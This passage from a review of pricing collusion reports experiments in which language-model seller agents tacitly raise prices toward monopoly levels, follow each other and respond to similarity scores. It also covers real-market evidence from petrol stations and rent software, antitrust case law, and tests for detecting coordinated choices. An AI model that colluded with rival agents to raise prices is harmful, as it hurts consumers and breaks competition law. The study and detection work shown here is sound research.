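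| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Price increases of this size can bring large profit gains. In the standard two-seller test market, a price 22% above the competitive level would put the profit-gain index at about 0.90, and a price 10% above it would put the index at about 0.49.

A difference in patience weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model (32 billion parameters) led with a high price, and the smaller one (14 billion) followed. This suggests that sellers who differ can still coordinate, as long as the difference gives them complementary roles.

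Language models can also coordinate with very simple software. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a rule that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it by one step after every round without a sale. From the third round on, the model charged the same price as the rule. Both sellers made sales when their prices tied, so the rule kept raising its price and the model matched each increase. They reached the highest allowed price in round 21 and stayed there. This was a single illustrative run, in which neither program had any information about the other beyond what it could observe in the market.

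Lee mixed the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each model used as little reasoning as its settings allowed. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05, and ran for 200 rounds. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, and the figures below come from the last 50 rounds of each run.

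| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average index when these models don't mix | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
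| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index for four GPT sellers was negative because their average price was far above the monopoly price, not because they competed. They lost customers who would have bought at a lower, more profitable price. Their prices kept drifting until the end of the experiment, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop most mixed markets from settling.

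Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. After correction for multiple comparisons, that result remained significant on one test (p = 0.049) but not on the test Lee treats as the main one (p = 0.117).

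In markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept prices high, but the DeepSeek sellers profited more by charging slightly less. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit-gain index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm maintains a high price and its rivals profit by charging slightly less.

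### A shared model as a correlation device

Lee's results also show that competing sellers who use the same model can start at the same price without a signal, a message or a shared history. All 220 Gemini sellers in the experiment charged exactly 3.00 in the first round, and all 220 Claude sellers charged 2.50.

Strictly speaking, the sellers' choices in this example aren't correlated, because the opening price never varies; the sellers are following a convention built into the model. But if a supplier replaced a model that opens at 3.00 with one that opens at 2.50, all its clients' opening prices would move together, even if nobody told the clients about the change. To an observer who didn't know about it either, the model would look like a correlation device.

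Sellers that use the same model could also coordinate more effectively through an outside signal. A published forecast can coordinate two hotels only if both read it the same way. Two copies of one model might both respond to a forecast of strong demand by raising prices 12%, while two different models might choose 5% and 15%. None of the pricing experiments described here gives sellers such a forecast, so this remains a prediction. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models from different companies behaved remarkably alike, so using different suppliers may not remove the effect completely.

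Treating the model's price as a recommendation lets researchers test whether a seller would gain by charging a different price. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, prices settled at the opening price of 3.00. By Lee's demand formula, each seller earned about 0.03 per round at that price, but a seller that alone cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54. In their notes, the sellers described this as stable cooperation, but it was a shared mistake, since each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

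When the price was near the monopoly level, sellers had profits to lose, but the threat of retaliation for undercutting was weak. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stayed put would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18% of the time. These sellers changed their prices much less often in general, so they did react to undercutting. But high prices seem to have lasted partly because the sellers had stopped trying other prices. Fish and colleagues found clearer punishment among GPT-4 agents, which lowered their prices for several rounds after a rival's cut.

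Mixing Gemini with Claude raised the index to 0.92, even though the two models open at different prices. Both are highly collusive alone, so mixing them should have lowered profits if a shared model were the main thing that helped sellers coordinate. The different opening prices appear to be one reason for the rise. Four of the 20 Gemini markets got stuck far above the monopoly price, but only one of the 20 mixed markets did. Sellers with the same model agree on a price more easily, but that price can be high enough to reduce their profits.

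Lee's experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of which model the sellers share, because replacing two Claude sellers with two DeepSeek sellers both makes the market more varied and adds a model that undercuts more often. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in the study Lee describes, found broadly similar levels of collusion in pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies. A model's own tendencies therefore seem to affect prices more than whether rivals share the model.

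### Signals that say how similar two agents are

Kundu and colleagues ran the only experiment in this section that varies an outside signal while holding the model fixed. Agents played a one-round prisoner's dilemma after reading a score for how similar the two players were, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They tested nine models and collected ten answers from each model at each score.

Without a score, all but one of the models defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. Each of the six began to cooperate every time at some score between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

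- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose between the two actions more or less at random.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

Many of the agents that responded treated the score as the probability that the other player would do the same as they did. In the market where each seller can charge 4 or 6, this belief can lead a seller to expect higher earnings from raising its price. Each seller earns 32 if both charge 4 and 36 if both charge 6. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 40 and the other earns 24. Suppose both charge 4, and one believes that its rival would match a switch to 6 with probability b and otherwise stay at 4. It expects to earn 36b + 24(1 − b) by switching, which is more than 32 if b is above 2/3.

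Suppose both sellers charge 6. A seller that cuts to 4 expects its rival to do the same with probability b, so its expected payoff is 32b + 40(1 − b). This is less than the 36 it gets by staying at 6 if b is above 1/2. For values of b between 1/2 and 2/3, sellers that reason this way would keep a high price but would not raise a low one. Kundu and colleagues call an outcome a similarity equilibrium if no seller reasoning this way would depart from it. It is the same as a Nash equilibrium when b is 0.

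A few agents instead assumed that a player who did not match them would do the opposite. Under that assumption, charging 6 is better only if b is above 0.8. The threshold is the same for the programs whose price experiments coincided (see the section on simulations), although those programs inferred the link from their profits and the agents read about it.

This reasoning is controversial because it treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what its rival will do, while standard game theory holds the rival's choice fixed. If the two choices are independent, an agent that cooperates because of the score gives up profit for nothing. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the standard way, concluding that even a score of 100% was no reason to cooperate.

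Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they read that a score existed but was currently unavailable. A meaningless score acts like a sunspot, but an ordinary sunspot can't make a self-interested player cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Language models may therefore respond to signals that should have no effect under the theory in earlier sections.

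This game is very different from a market. The agents had two actions and played once, so no one could exploit a cooperative rival over time. Adding players made cooperation much harder. If each of three rivals would follow an agent's switch with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all three would follow is about 0.73. Some models also cooperated much less when the score was described as a measure of how different the players were instead of how similar.

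### Measuring correlation in agents' choices

Two other studies analyse joint behaviour without testing whether a signal changes it. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) observe that neither people nor language models obey recommendations perfectly. Their version of correlated equilibrium therefore allows each player to gain a small amount by disobeying, up to a limit called slack, and predicts the most random pattern of play within that limit. In the two-price market, a pattern in which both sellers always charge 6 would need a slack of at least 4, because a seller gains 4 by undercutting.

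The data include 201,600 one-round decisions by six versions of GPT-5. Overall, the new model described these agents' play better than a standard model in which players make mistakes independently. But the new model is also more flexible, since with two players and two actions each it can adjust four slack values, while the standard model has at most two parameters. Its better fit therefore does not show that the agents were coordinating, and Zhao and colleagues do not present the data as a test of any common cue.

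In *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024) study how to tell agents that share a signal from agents that pass each other information. Suppose two sellers each charge a high or a low price, and each privately knows whether its own stock is low or full. They may share any signal unrelated to their stock levels. Their behaviour is separable if each seller's price depends only on the signal and its own stock.

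A shared signal can make such sellers' prices match very often, but it cannot produce every pattern of matches. If, for a given reading of the signal, the two sellers charge the same price whenever at least one has low stock, then their low-stock prices are equal, and each seller's full-stock price equals the other's low-stock price. They must therefore also charge the same price when both have full stock.

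Let E be the share of rounds in which prices match minus the share in which they differ. For separable sellers,

E(low, low) + E(low, full) + E(full, low) − E(full, full) ≤ 2.

Sellers whose prices always match in the first three cases and always differ in the fourth would score 4. No shared signal of the permitted kind could produce that score, so information about at least one seller's stock must have reached the other. A test that looked at each seller's prices separately could miss this, because each seller might still charge the high price half the time in every case, regardless of the other's stock.

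Kashaev and colleagues built a pair of agents to produce this kind of pattern. Both used the same language model, Qwen3-14B, to infer hidden facts from short records of actions and results. A fixed rule, designed for the purpose, then chose the final actions. The pair passed the simpler test but failed the separability test. Because the language model did not discover collusion by itself, the experiment shows what the test can detect, not what agents are likely to do.

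Two sellers could pass the test and still be colluding through a sunspot, because separable behaviour can include any amount of coordination through a shared random signal. They could also fail it without having communicated, because the test is valid only if the signal is unrelated to their stock levels. In a real market, a forecast of strong demand might reach both sellers just as their stocks were running low.

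## Observations of real markets with common signals and pricing software

Economists who study real markets can rarely run experiments, so they must infer from records of prices and sales whether sellers coordinated or just reacted to the same conditions. This identification problem is harder when sellers share a forecast, because the forecast can be both real information and a cue to collude.

### Why matching prices prove little

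Suppose two firms compete or collude in the linear market from earlier sections, where each sells a − 2p + r units at no cost. In quiet weeks a is 12, in busy weeks it is 15, and both firms see an accurate forecast of it. If they compete, both charge 4 in quiet weeks and 5 in busy ones. If they collude fully, both charge 6 and 7.5. Their prices match every week, so the correlation between the prices is 1 whether the firms compete or collude.

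An economist who knew the firms' costs could tell from the level of prices whether they were colluding, but firms rarely disclose their costs. With a cost of k per unit, the competitive price is (a + 2k)/3. Competing firms with a cost of 3 would therefore charge 6 in quiet weeks, the same as colluding firms with no costs, and each firm would sell 6 units in both cases. In busy weeks the competing firms would charge 7 and the colluding firms 7.5, but the two prices would be equal if the competing firms' cost rose to 3.75 when they were busy.

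Economists learn more when a signal changes for reasons unrelated to demand or costs, such as a government starting to publish prices. If software is the suspected cause, they can compare sellers that adopted it at different times. This comparison is more informative if margins (prices minus costs) rose most where rivals had adopted it too. Rivals' reactions to a price cut can also show whether undercutting would have been profitable. All of this evidence can be misleading, since governments tend to intervene in markets that already worry them, and a firm may buy software just when it expects demand to grow.

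### When a public signal changed

In 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices of those grades instead rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that neither an economic upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They thought a better explanation was that publication had softened competition. A firm gains less from giving one customer a discount if its rivals will soon read about it.

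The Danish figures described the sellers' own behaviour, so sellers could use them to detect undercutting, as firms use the market price in Green and Porter's model. A legal limit on interest rates contains no such information. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, studied US credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped card interest rates. Banks that all charge the maximum are not necessarily colluding, because each may be charging less than it would without the cap. Knittel and Stango therefore used a statistical model to separate banks that the cap constrained from banks that had matched a cap above their competitive rate. They concluded that tacit collusion at such caps was common early in the decade and faded as the market became national. Their result depends on how well the model predicts what banks would have charged without a cap.

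In Perth, petrol stations must announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours, and a government website publishes the prices. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) tracks every station in the city for 15 years. It finds that BP used price leadership and experiments to establish a pattern its rivals could follow, in which prices jumped every Thursday and fell by small, regular amounts on the other days. Margins rose as the pattern became established. Thursday has no obvious bearing on the cost of petrol, so the calendar worked much like a sunspot. But BP had to show its rivals the pattern by raising its own price first, so the stations did not coordinate through the calendar alone.

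Elsewhere in Australia, the large petrol chains subscribed to a private service that frequently updated them on each other's prices. One chain, Coles Express, gave up its access after a legal settlement, while its main rivals kept theirs. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues found that competition then softened and margins rose. They explain that a chain that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot respond quickly to them, which commits it to its own price and encourages it to lead on price. Keppo and colleagues found the reverse among language-model agents, whose prices were lower when one agent had less data than the other.

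### German petrol stations

The software itself is easier to study in Germany, where petrol prices are public and pricing programs that learn from data became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations before and after they seemed to adopt such a program.

Stations do not announce when they adopt pricing software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), who were part of the team, describe how they looked for sudden changes in four things: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how its price responded to crude oil prices, and how its price responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these came within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met that test, and most of the changes came in the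 summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from stations that don't, perhaps because they expect better business. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office might subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. The method would fail if brands that pushed the software also made other changes that raised margins at the same time, such as a new pricing policy.

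Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing software raised stations' margins by roughly 15%. Assad and colleagues report that stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted it. A notice from MSI (2024) for a talk by Ershov gives 30% for the same markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite 28% for markets with two stations, from an early working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020).

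A large percentage change in a station's margin can have little effect on the pump price. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, a 40% higher margin would add 3.2 cents, or 2.3% of the price.

Better demand forecasts would have helped isolated stations too, so their lack of any gain suggests that the gains elsewhere came from weaker competition. Consistent with this, in markets where every station adopted the software, a station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. If a cut wins extra customers for an hour instead of a day, a station has much less reason to make one.

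This evidence is weaker than it looks. Faster reaction to rivals was one of the four changes used to identify adopters, so the method built in some increase in speed. A highly competitive station would also match cuts quickly. The difference between cuts and rises is harder to explain in these ways.

Stations could see one another's prices before and after they adopted pricing software, so the study shows what changed when software started reading a signal that was already public. The researchers could not observe suppliers, so they could not tell whether competing stations bought the same program. A shared supplier could have combined its clients' data or linked their price experiments, as in the simulations described earlier, while separate programs would have had to learn from public prices.

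### Forecasting or coordination in apartment rents

Data on US apartments do identify the supplier of the pricing software. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) assembled annual rents and occupancy rates for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They worked out which management companies used pricing software, and when, from conference surveys, press releases and company announcements. By 2019, managers were using it for about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments. Almost all users had either YieldStar, made by RealPage, a property-software company, or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of recommended rents.

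Landlords' pricing software could affect rents by helping each landlord adjust to demand sooner, or by recommending rents that maximise its clients' joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim show that these two mechanisms lead to different patterns.

| | Faster adjustment, in a recession | Faster adjustment, in a boom | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' rents, compared with non-users' | Lower | Higher | The same or higher |
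| Users' occupancy, compared with non-users' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Users' rents as more landlords adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Users' occupancy as more landlords adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

In a recession, a landlord who uses pricing software to cut rents early attracts tenants from landlords who are slow to react. As more landlords adopt the software, there are fewer slow landlords to take tenants from, so each user's advantage shrinks. In a boom, faster adjustment and joint pricing both lead users to charge higher rents than non-users, so comparing the two groups cannot show which one caused the difference.

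Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that used pricing software with non-users of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. In 2009, users charged about 3.8% less, which joint pricing cannot explain. In 2015, they charged about 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. When Calder-Wang and Kim instead predicted adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where a management company operated, the 2009 discount was about 16%. The size of the discount is therefore much less certain than its existence. The evidence on occupancy in 2009 is weaker, because users' gain of 0.4 percentage points was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

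They then looked at neighbourhoods (census tracts) within the same metropolitan area. For YieldStar users, having all neighbours on the same software rather than none was associated with rents about 4% higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower. For LRO users, the figures were about 7% and 5.6 points. The share of neighbours using the other company's software made no significant difference. The lower occupancy counts against the explanation that software simply spread fastest where demand was growing, because apartments there should have been fuller.

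Rising costs could still explain the pattern. If buildings became more expensive to run in the neighbourhoods where pricing software spread, competing landlords there would charge more and fill fewer apartments, just as colluding landlords would.

### Inferring conduct from implied costs

Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% on its own would lose about 3% of its tenants. If every building in the data raised rents by 1%, they would lose only about 1.3%, because tenants would have fewer cheaper alternatives. These responses determine the markup that landlords would charge if they competed and the markup they would charge if users of the same software maximised joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives the landlords' implied cost under each assumption.

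Suppose two similar buildings charge $1,540 and $1,500, and only the first has close rivals that use its software. If competition would give both a markup of $450, their costs must be $1,090 and $1,050. If joint pricing would give them markups of $490 and $450, both have a cost of $1,050. Joint pricing is the better explanation unless buildings cost more to run when their neighbours use the same software. The actual test applies this logic statistically, using differences in the surrounding competition that should affect markups but not costs.

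For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint pricing among users of the same software over competition. The test statistic was 2.21 for LRO and 2.82 for RealPage in the paper's results table, but 2.67 and 2.93 in its text. All four values are above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. The test found no significant evidence that users of one company's software coordinated with users of the other's. It was inconclusive about full coordination across the merged company's clients in 2018 and 2019.

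The same test favoured a model in which landlords gave other users' profits only a tenth of the weight they gave their own. It is therefore stronger evidence against pure competition than for full joint pricing. It does not show how coordination came about. Calder-Wang and Kim mention several possibilities, including an instruction in the code to maximise joint profit, programs that learned to collude, and a statistical mistake that made tenants seem less sensitive to rent than they were. They did not have the code and do not claim to have detected an agreement.

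Pricing software could also raise rents and lower occupancy without any coordination, by leading landlords to wait for better offers. A landlord who rents out an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it for more next month. In Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol's model, the basis of an article in PYMNTS, this makes some vacancies worthwhile. Calder-Wang and Kim leave such waiting out of their model because they consider it less important for year-long leases than for hotel rooms or flights. But waiting alone would not obviously explain why a building's rent depended on how many neighbours used the same software.

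### How much coordination might have added to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim calculate that joint pricing would have added $24.90 a month to the average user's rent in 2019, up from $13.60 in 2009. The 2019 increase is about 1.7% of the average rent of $1,431 in the ten cities. These estimates are the difference between two models' predictions and assume that landlords coordinated fully within each software group.

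The figure is small partly because, on average, 79% of tenants leaving a building in the data over its rent would choose a home outside the data, and only 21% would choose another building in it. About a third of the apartments in the data used pricing software, so a building that raised its rent would lose perhaps 7% of its departing tenants to other buildings using software. The article in PYMNTS suggests that high occupancy reduced the gain further, for the reason given in the section on design.

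Estimates of the total vary with what the calculation assumes:

- Calder-Wang and Kim give about $1.5 billion a year for 4.2 million apartments across the country. Their own monthly figure of $24.90 comes to about $1.25 billion.
- Calder-Wang and Kim presented $53 a month as their main result at a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026. The paper reaches that figure by assuming that YieldStar and LRO users all priced jointly after the merger, although RealPage said in 2024 that the two systems had separate databases.
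- Neither figure includes rent increases by landlords without the software, who could charge more if their rivals did.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (CEA, 2024) also aimed to measure coordination separately from any benefit of better forecasting. It estimates that RealPage's software sets rents for almost a quarter of apartments in multifamily buildings. In an appendix, the government's economists took tenants' sensitivity to rent from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim. In that draft, a single building lost 4.79% of its tenants if it alone raised rent by 1%, while buildings as a group lost 1.93% if they all did. The economists assumed that the sensitivity facing software users fell linearly from the first figure to the second as the software spread.

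At a software share of 25%, the straight line gives a sensitivity of 4.08. A standard formula sets price at cost × e/(e − 1), where e is the sensitivity, so rents would be about 4.9% higher than under competition. With the 2026 paper's lower sensitivities, 3.26 and 1.30, the same calculation gives about 8.5%. Both results are much larger than 1.7% because the straight line does not account for which buildings departing tenants would choose. The calculation also assumes coordination, so it is not evidence that coordination took place.

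Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated the benefit of better forecasting, by comparing non-users' markups with the most profitable ones. Non-users' markups were about 49% too high from 2009 to 2011, 21% too low from 2012 to 2015 and 29% too low from 2016 to 2019. In Seattle in 2009, when few landlords had the software, it mainly lowered users' rents. By 2019, better pricing and coordination were both raising users' rents there. Slow reactions could plausibly explain the first two figures, but they are a less convincing explanation for the third, because the recovery was already well known by 2016. Some non-users may have preferred full buildings, or the model's estimates of their costs may have been wrong.

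### What information alone could do

Sharing data can change rivals' prices even when they don't collude. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to test whether this could explain rents under RealPage's software. They use the Bayes correlated equilibrium described in the section on design, which covers every way a mediator could inform landlords before a single round of rent-setting. They then look for the landlord costs at which the observed rents would be possible without collusion.

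In the linear market, for example, suppose a is 9 or 15 with equal probability, and an economist knows this but not what the firms know. If each firm chooses its best price given its information, the average price is 4 + 2k/3, where k is the unit cost, whatever that information is. Perfect forecasts, no forecasts and private recommendations change only how much prices vary around that average. An average price of 5 would therefore require a unit cost of 1.5. If accounts showed a cost of only 0.5, information alone could not explain the price, and the economist would have to look for something like punishment over time.

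With more realistic demand, information can affect average prices, so the method gives a range of possible costs instead of a single value. Rents inside the range fall into what Calder-Wang and colleagues call a "gray zone", where better information is enough to explain them but collusion remains possible. Unlike the earlier market studies, this approach treats the software as a correlation device in the full sense. Ruling out competition still requires independent evidence about costs.

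### Separating the signal from the software

The Danish, credit-card and Australian studies are about signals. People at competing firms could interpret a published price, a legal cap or a weekday themselves, so the findings do not depend on software that learns. The German study is about algorithms, because stations adopted software while public prices remained available to everyone. A landlord who adopts RealPage's software gets both a new pricing method and recommendations that draw on other landlords' data. No market study yet isolates the effect of a common signal on sellers that already use pricing algorithms.

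According to the Justice Department's complaint against RealPage, the rental pricing program LRO needs less non-public data from competitors than another program, YieldStar, does. If pooled private data were the main cause of higher rents, having neighbours with the same software should have a larger effect for YieldStar. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is larger for LRO, at about 7% compared with 4%, but the difference could be due to chance. RealPage's purchase of LRO might have allowed a cleaner comparison if the company had merged the two programs' databases. Calder-Wang and Kim found that the purchase had no significant effect on rents or occupancy, as one would expect if the systems stayed separate.

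A settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 could provide a better test of whether sharing data raises rents. As Calder-Wang and Kim describe it, RealPage would have to stop using competitors' non-public data to recommend rents, though landlords could keep using the software. If rents then fell most in neighbourhoods with many users, sharing data had probably raised them. But the settlement would also restrict what clients discuss at user meetings and remove features that limit rent cuts, so economists would still have to work out which of the three changes lowered rents.

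## How competition authorities and courts have treated shared pricing signals

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Two firms that each raise their prices after reading the same index break this law only if they agreed to do so. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful".

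Lawyers and economists use the word "tacit" differently. To a US judge, a tacit agreement is a real agreement that nobody put into words, and it is as illegal as a written one. Economists use "tacit collusion" mostly for what lawyers call "conscious parallelism", in which each firm watches its rivals and then makes its own decision. This is lawful even if customers pay the monopoly price.

### Agreements and concerted practices

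Conspirators rarely leave a written agreement behind, so courts let plaintiffs prove one from circumstances. Parallel prices aren't enough, because rivals often act alike when conditions change. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", which are further facts that point to an agreement. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on hotel software, lists three common kinds:

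- a motive to fix prices
- actions that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market
- signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances between rivals.

In a market with few sellers, showing that the sellers had a motive to collude and did not undercut each other may prove very little. Each seller may keep its price high simply because it expects its rivals to retaliate if it cuts. An economist would treat that threat of retaliation as the mark of collusion, but in court it can be an innocent explanation for the high prices.

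If plaintiffs prove that competitors agreed on prices, the agreement is illegal per se, meaning that the court doesn't ask whether it did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, though they can also be evidence of price-fixing. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a shared supplier (the hub). To prove price-fixing, plaintiffs must also show a "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves.

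EU law reaches further because Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Since its *Dyestuffs* judgment of 1972, the EU's Court of Justice has applied this term to firms that knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. The firms need some contact, but it can be indirect, and only one firm needs to share information. If a firm learns a rival's plans in this way and stays in the market, the Court presumes that the firm took them into account. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing.

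The two systems would probably treat three kinds of common signal as follows:

| Signal | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A public index that every seller reads | Lawful unless the sellers agreed to follow it | Lawful unless the sellers agreed to follow it or used it to contact each other |
| Recommendations from a vendor that pools rivals' private data | Possible evidence of a price-fixing agreement; the exchange of data may also be unlawful in itself | Probably a concerted practice if the sellers knew, or should have foreseen, how the vendor would use their data |
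| A sunspot that independent programs learn to follow | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, because the sellers had no contact |

The entries on the sunspot are inferences, since no court has decided such a case. Even if a manager discovered what the program was doing and left it running, that would still look like conscious parallelism in the United States unless the manager had some understanding with a rival. EU law is less certain if programs learn to send each other signals through their prices, because a court might treat those signals as contact.

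### Prices that sellers publish for each other

In 1992, the US Justice Department sued eight large airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned. The company collected fares from the airlines every day and sent them to travel agents' computers and to all the other airlines. An airline could attach a "first ticket date" to a fare, which was the earliest day anyone could buy it.

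The Department alleged that airlines used these dates to negotiate. An airline would file a higher fare due to start in two weeks, then see whether its rivals matched the increase. If they did not, it could postpone or withdraw the fare without losing any customers. Airlines also allegedly used codes and end dates to link fares on different routes. An airline could then show a rival that it would stop discounting on a route important to the rival if the rival did the same on a route important to the first airline.

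The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing, two of them when the case began and the other six in 1994. Under the settlements, for ten years they could not publish first ticket dates or use fare codes to link one fare to another. They could publish end dates only for sales advertised to the public. No court decided whether the original system was illegal.

The airlines' signals were public in theory, but passengers could make little use of an announced increase that might never take effect. European cases have also considered whether price announcements serve customers or mainly inform rivals. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice overturned most of a decision against producers that announced their prices to customers each quarter. It reasoned that announcements to buyers did not by themselves make a producer any surer of what its rivals would do. Parallel prices could prove a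 concerted practice only if there was no other plausible explanation, and the court found one in the structure of the market. In 2016, 14 container shipping lines settled a European Commission investigation into their announcements of intended rate increases. They promised that future announcements would give customers more useful information and commit the lines to a maximum price.

A seller that must honour an announced price takes a risk by announcing a high one. A firm using an outside index avoids this risk, but the index doesn't commit its rivals to a price.

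### A message from a booking platform

Eturas ran an online booking system for travel agencies in Lithuania. In August 2009, it posted a message in the system telling agencies that it would limit their online discounts to 3%. It then changed the software so that agencies had to take extra steps to offer a larger discount. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, although it had no evidence that the agencies had discussed the cap with each other.

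In *Eturas* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice if they did nothing about it. An agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above the cap. The authority could not assume an agency had read the message just because Eturas sent it. A Lithuanian court then applied these principles to the individual agencies.

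Eturas was a mediator sending a public signal with an obvious meaning. Each agency could see that the message concerned every agency on the platform. A US court would probably look for more evidence that the agencies had accepted an invitation to act together. In both the EU and the US, silence is easier to interpret as consent when the message openly proposes a common price than when it only reports the state of the market.

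### Reports compiled from rivals' data

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected detailed private data from meat processors and sold them reports based on it. In a case that began in 2023, the US government and six states accused the company of unlawful information sharing. According to the Justice Department (2026), the reports covered prices, margins, inventories and operations, and the sharing reduced output and raised the prices of chicken, pork and turkey. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) reports that the participating processors sold more than 90% of the country's chicken and turkey and 80% of its pork.

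In its case against Agri Stats, the government did not have to prove that the processors had agreed on prices, because the case was about the harm from sharing information. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the authorities rarely pursue this theory. A judge refused Agri Stats' request to decide the case without a trial, but the parties proposed a settlement on May 7, 2026, shortly before the trial date. According to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), the company maintained that its reports had helped chicken producers expand production and cut costs.

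Under the proposed terms, Agri Stats would stop selling its books of sales reports and stop identifying or ranking the companies behind the figures, with narrow exceptions. According to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc.* (2026), the data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and anyone could buy most of it on reasonable terms. A trustee would monitor compliance. When the Justice Department announced the settlement, a judge still had to approve it after a public comment period. The American Economic Liberties Project objected that the settlement only restricts what processors may share with Agri Stats.

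Older data would make it harder to punish undercutting, but the delay alone might not prevent collusion. Suppose firms earn 10 a week when they collude and 5 in a price war, and a firm that undercuts earns 18 until its rivals find out six weeks later. Collusion can last if δ⁶ ≥ 8/13, which means a weekly discount factor (δ) of at least about 0.92. Most firms value next week's profit much more highly than that. Hiding individual companies' figures may do more to prevent collusion, because it makes undercutting harder to detect.

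Opening the reports to everyone would help meat buyers negotiate, but processors would still see them. Danish concrete prices rose after the government published what firms charged, so public access alone is not a reliable safeguard.

### RealPage and the landlords

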